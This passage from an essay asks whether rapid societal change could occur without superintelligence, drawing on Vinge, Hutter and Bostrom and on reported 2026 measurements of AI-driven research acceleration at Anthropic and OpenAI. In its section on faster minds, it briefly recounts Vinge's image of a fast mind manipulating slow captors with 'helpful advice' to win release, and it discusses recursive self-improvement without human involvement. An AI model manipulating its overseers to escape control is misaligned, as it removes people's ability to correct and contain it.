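Here X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, and Y is the output of the current stage. All three start at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21 per cent. Even an infinite X raises Y by only 26 per cent, because the stage still needs human effort.

Users are a further bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The data don't show whether this is because the additional apps were poor or because people need more time to discover them.

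This is good evidence that absorption can lag far behind invention. But Vinge predicted that progress would end, whereas releases still rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of AI, so their figures may not apply elsewhere. They couldn't measure quality directly, and they left out the software that companies write for their own use.

Other industries could absorb change more slowly or more quickly. A new medicine needs years of trials, whereas a cheaper way of making steel can spread without customers noticing. A few years of data also can't show how long a bottleneck will last. Interactive agents raised software releases by 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for autocomplete, partly because agents also help with the stages after writing code.

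The bottleneck is a shortage of programmers to review all the code now being submitted, not a problem too hard for a human mind. Machines with the same ability as ordinary programmers could clear the backlog. They couldn't make people want more apps, but some changes don't depend on what most people want or understand. For example, an automated factory can put its workers out of a job before any of them learns how it works.

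### Is a fast-changing society already a superintelligence?

If people did keep up, a critic could say they had done so by becoming superintelligent together. Vinge's account of intelligence amplification supports this objection. He held that whenever people get better at finding and sharing information, they have in some sense increased their natural intelligence, usually without recognising it.

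Several of the projects Vinge recommended in 1993 involved teams. He wanted chess tournaments to admit pairs of humans and computers, to find out whether a pair could beat either alone. He thought office networks could help a group concentrate on its task and use each member's expertise without the usual clashes of ego, and he suggested treating such a group as a "combination organism". He thought the internet was progressing faster than the other projects and might bring about the singularity first. He believed computer systems would already have broken down under their own complexity if the people who ran them had been unable to ask for help on Usenet, an early discussion network.

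Other projects would connect computers directly to the brain. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would need a web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link without giving up normal sight would be much harder, so Vinge proposed experiments in which an animal embryo's brain grew around the electrodes.

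Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a safer route than AI, but he became unsure. One early reader of the paper told him that amplification would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have evolved competitive instincts that a newly designed mind might lack.

A definition of superintelligence loose enough to include people amplified by today's technology would make it part of any rapid change from now on, but it would also include much earlier societies. People have pooled their knowledge since the Stone Age, and writing amplified human memory thousands of years before the internet. If humanity has always been a collective superintelligence, then saying that a singularity requires superintelligence rules nothing out, and the requirement can't explain why some periods change much faster than others.

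Under Bostrom's stricter threshold, a group must vastly outperform any current cognitive system to count as a superintelligence. Whether rapid change would produce one depends on what "current" means. Today's scientists collectively outperform those of 1600 in nearly every field. If "current" means whatever existed before the change began, modern science may be a superintelligence, and so may the result of any transformation that greatly increases knowledge. Such a superintelligence would be mainly a product of the change, and would appear too gradually to explain how the change began. If "current" means today's institutions, the industrial revolution happened without superintelligence, and a future upheaval might too.

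Growth in output also differs from growth in intelligence. A country with ten times as many steelworks makes ten times as much steel without getting better at solving problems. The AI researcher Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that even adding more thinkers may not make a group much cleverer. A bigger society produces more inventions per year, which might look like an intelligence explosion to someone who regards the society as a single organism. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but nobody knows whether the advantage keeps growing with size. Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

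Hutter makes a better case against amplification through brain interfaces. A biological brain can take in only so much, however good its connection to a computer. If an amplified person kept improving, nearly all the improvement would happen in the artificial part, until the brain became unnecessary. Amplification would therefore either level off or turn into machine intelligence, and it could drive a singularity without superintelligence only if it levelled off.

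### Do faster minds count?

Vinge illustrated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs much faster, by asking readers to imagine being locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the captors. Over several years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to release.

A mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Such minds could transform the world using only ideas that humans could have had, but they might also create superintelligence in the process.

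In a speed explosion, minds run faster and faster, while in an intelligence explosion they become able to think better. Hutter notes that the philosopher David Chalmers considered a combination of the two, but either could in principle happen alone.

Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's argument for a speed explosion. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every two years. Equally clever machines then take over the research and run on the computers they design. After two years they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total time approaches four years but never reaches it. The tenth doubling comes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, when the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but no cleverer.

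Research would fall behind this schedule, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory or grow a crystal. But the argument shows how progress could accelerate through faster thinking alone.

Hutter asks who would notice rapid change. He imagines simulated people in a virtual world ("insiders") and biological humans watching from the real one ("outsiders").

| Use of extra computing power | Effect for insiders | Effect for outsiders |
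|---|---|---|
| Speed up the whole virtual world | Life feels the same, but the real world seems to slow down | Insiders become too fast to follow |
| Speed up insiders but not their surroundings | They can think longer about each observation, but have less new information per thought | Insiders make better decisions, perhaps up to a limit |
| Add more insiders at the same speed | Society grows, but no individual becomes cleverer | The virtual society may invent more per year |

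When the whole virtual world speeds up, outsiders can at first record events and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later they can measure only crude statistics. They might not even recognise that they are watching intelligent beings, because an efficient society would compress its information to save space, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

For the outsiders, change would be extremely fast and impossible to predict, even though nobody had become more intelligent. If the virtual society grew by turning more and more matter into computers, the outsiders would also face the more practical danger of having to compete with it for resources.

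Hutter doubts that speed is the same as intelligence. He asks whether, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can become faster but not better. A person could understand what very fast human minds were doing by watching a recording in slow motion, but a dog couldn't understand a human engineer at any speed.

Outside games as simple as noughts and crosses, though, more time to think usually improves performance. An engineer who thought a thousand times faster could do a century's mental work in about five weeks. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and such a mind would greatly exceed any human at almost everything that depends on thought. A singularity that relied on it would therefore involve superintelligence. Minds that ran twice as fast as ours would hardly qualify, and there is no natural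 boundary between the two speeds. A singularity that relied on brain emulations running at human speed would avoid this problem.

### Would superintelligence soon follow?

Vinge thought that if people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He also thought that nobody could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that another country got it first. If he was right, a singularity could happen without superintelligence only by happening before it.

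The argument is strongest for an automated economy. Machines that could do every human job could also do AI research. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Binder's factories would take several years to approach full speed, so superintelligence could arrive while most were still under construction.

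However, a change can be complete even if it later leads to another. Farming eventually made industry possible, but the Neolithic Revolution didn't need steam engines. If Shalizi is right that the industrial revolution was a singularity and was over by 1918, it was complete decades before anyone wrote an AI program. The succession argument therefore limits only future singularities, which would have to finish before superintelligence arrived.

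Change might also stop before it produced superintelligence. Hutter reports Chalmers's list of possible obstacles to a singularity. Some concern intelligence itself, such as diminishing returns, where each improvement makes the next one harder. Others are events or choices, such as a disaster, active prevention or disinclination. Hutter and Chalmers both consider disinclination the most likely obstacle, though neither thinks it very likely.

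Hutter adds that engineering difficulties could halt the process early and result in something more like one of Hanson's jumps between growth modes. He would not call that a singularity, because he uses the word for infinite change in a finite time. But a jump that permanently removed people from work and power could still end human affairs as we know them.

Rapid change without superintelligence requires AI that becomes good enough to replace most workers and then stops improving. There is little reason to expect a natural limit at that level, and Hutter finds no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale of possible intelligence. A political limit is easier to imagine, since governments might welcome robots that build houses but forbid machines that design better machines. Vinge's point about competition would apply to that ban too.

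### What AI could do in late 2026

By late 2026, AI could solve mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers using nearly the same formula. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly. The proofs establish that no method based on addition and multiplication can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

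Yet AI still failed at much ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks set by its researchers. In October, working without human help, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

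The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers ask agents to do, rather than from greater ability.

People also still made the main decisions. In August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among programmers.

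AI development has sped up despite the bottlenecks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

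The estimate of a doubling rests partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

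Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Observers disagree about what this record implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without people, less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Naam compared estimates of the longest task that models can finish 80 per cent of the time. Forecasts based on benchmark scores were 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own staff's work and 41 times what Google measured.

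Part of that gap may come from the tasks. Benchmark designers choose problems that have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible or describe it badly. If a fifth of the requests were impossible to complete, even a perfect agent could complete at most 80 per cent. Still, real research includes badly described problems, and an AI that replaced researchers would have to deal with them.

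The figures support the succession argument more than they refute it. AI research is already accelerating, while Binder's industrial explosion has hardly begun. If that order holds, superintelligence is more likely to come before a fully automated economy than after it. But METR measured only that models are improving faster, and nobody knows how much more they would have to improve to reach superintelligence.

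### Why uneven ability blurs the threshold

Even a simple numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speedup of 1.97, but no measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish that from 2.

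METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on the future models and overall progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic had set the threshold and had all the data, but it still could not simply look up when the threshold was crossed.

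It is even harder to put a date on superintelligence, because it involves many abilities instead of one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's newer tests of public models, which included tasks that call for judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this kind of design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

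AI companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which helps to explain the difference. A computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, so a model can practise on millions of examples. But finding out whether a research direction was good may take years.

The choice of scale can also create or hide a threshold. METR measures AI by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A model could move well past a 20-minute threshold after improving very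 little.

Hutter gives a purely mathematical example of the same problem. Suppose a chess program's skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to a perfect 1. If someone measures the same skill as 1/(1 − I), the score goes to infinity at a definite date. The program still plays exactly the same chess, so a singularity in the score need not be a singularity in anything else.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to outperform people in virtually all domains, so an AI that can settle a famous problem in mathematics but can't reliably design a useful test doesn't meet it. Such an AI won't qualify until its weakest abilities improve, but its effect on the world may depend mostly on its strongest ones. An AI that was superhuman at chemistry and engineering could transform industry while still poor at choosing research projects, because people could choose them for it.

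A singularity before superintelligence is therefore more plausible if AI abilities improve unevenly than if they all pass human level together. But uneven improvement also brings back the problem of whether a collective can count as a superintelligence. A team in which AI does the mathematics and people supply the judgement might outperform every existing institution at nearly everything, although neither the AI nor the people could do so alone. If such teams transformed the world over the next decade, observers who agreed on what had happened could still disagree about whether the teams were superintelligent.
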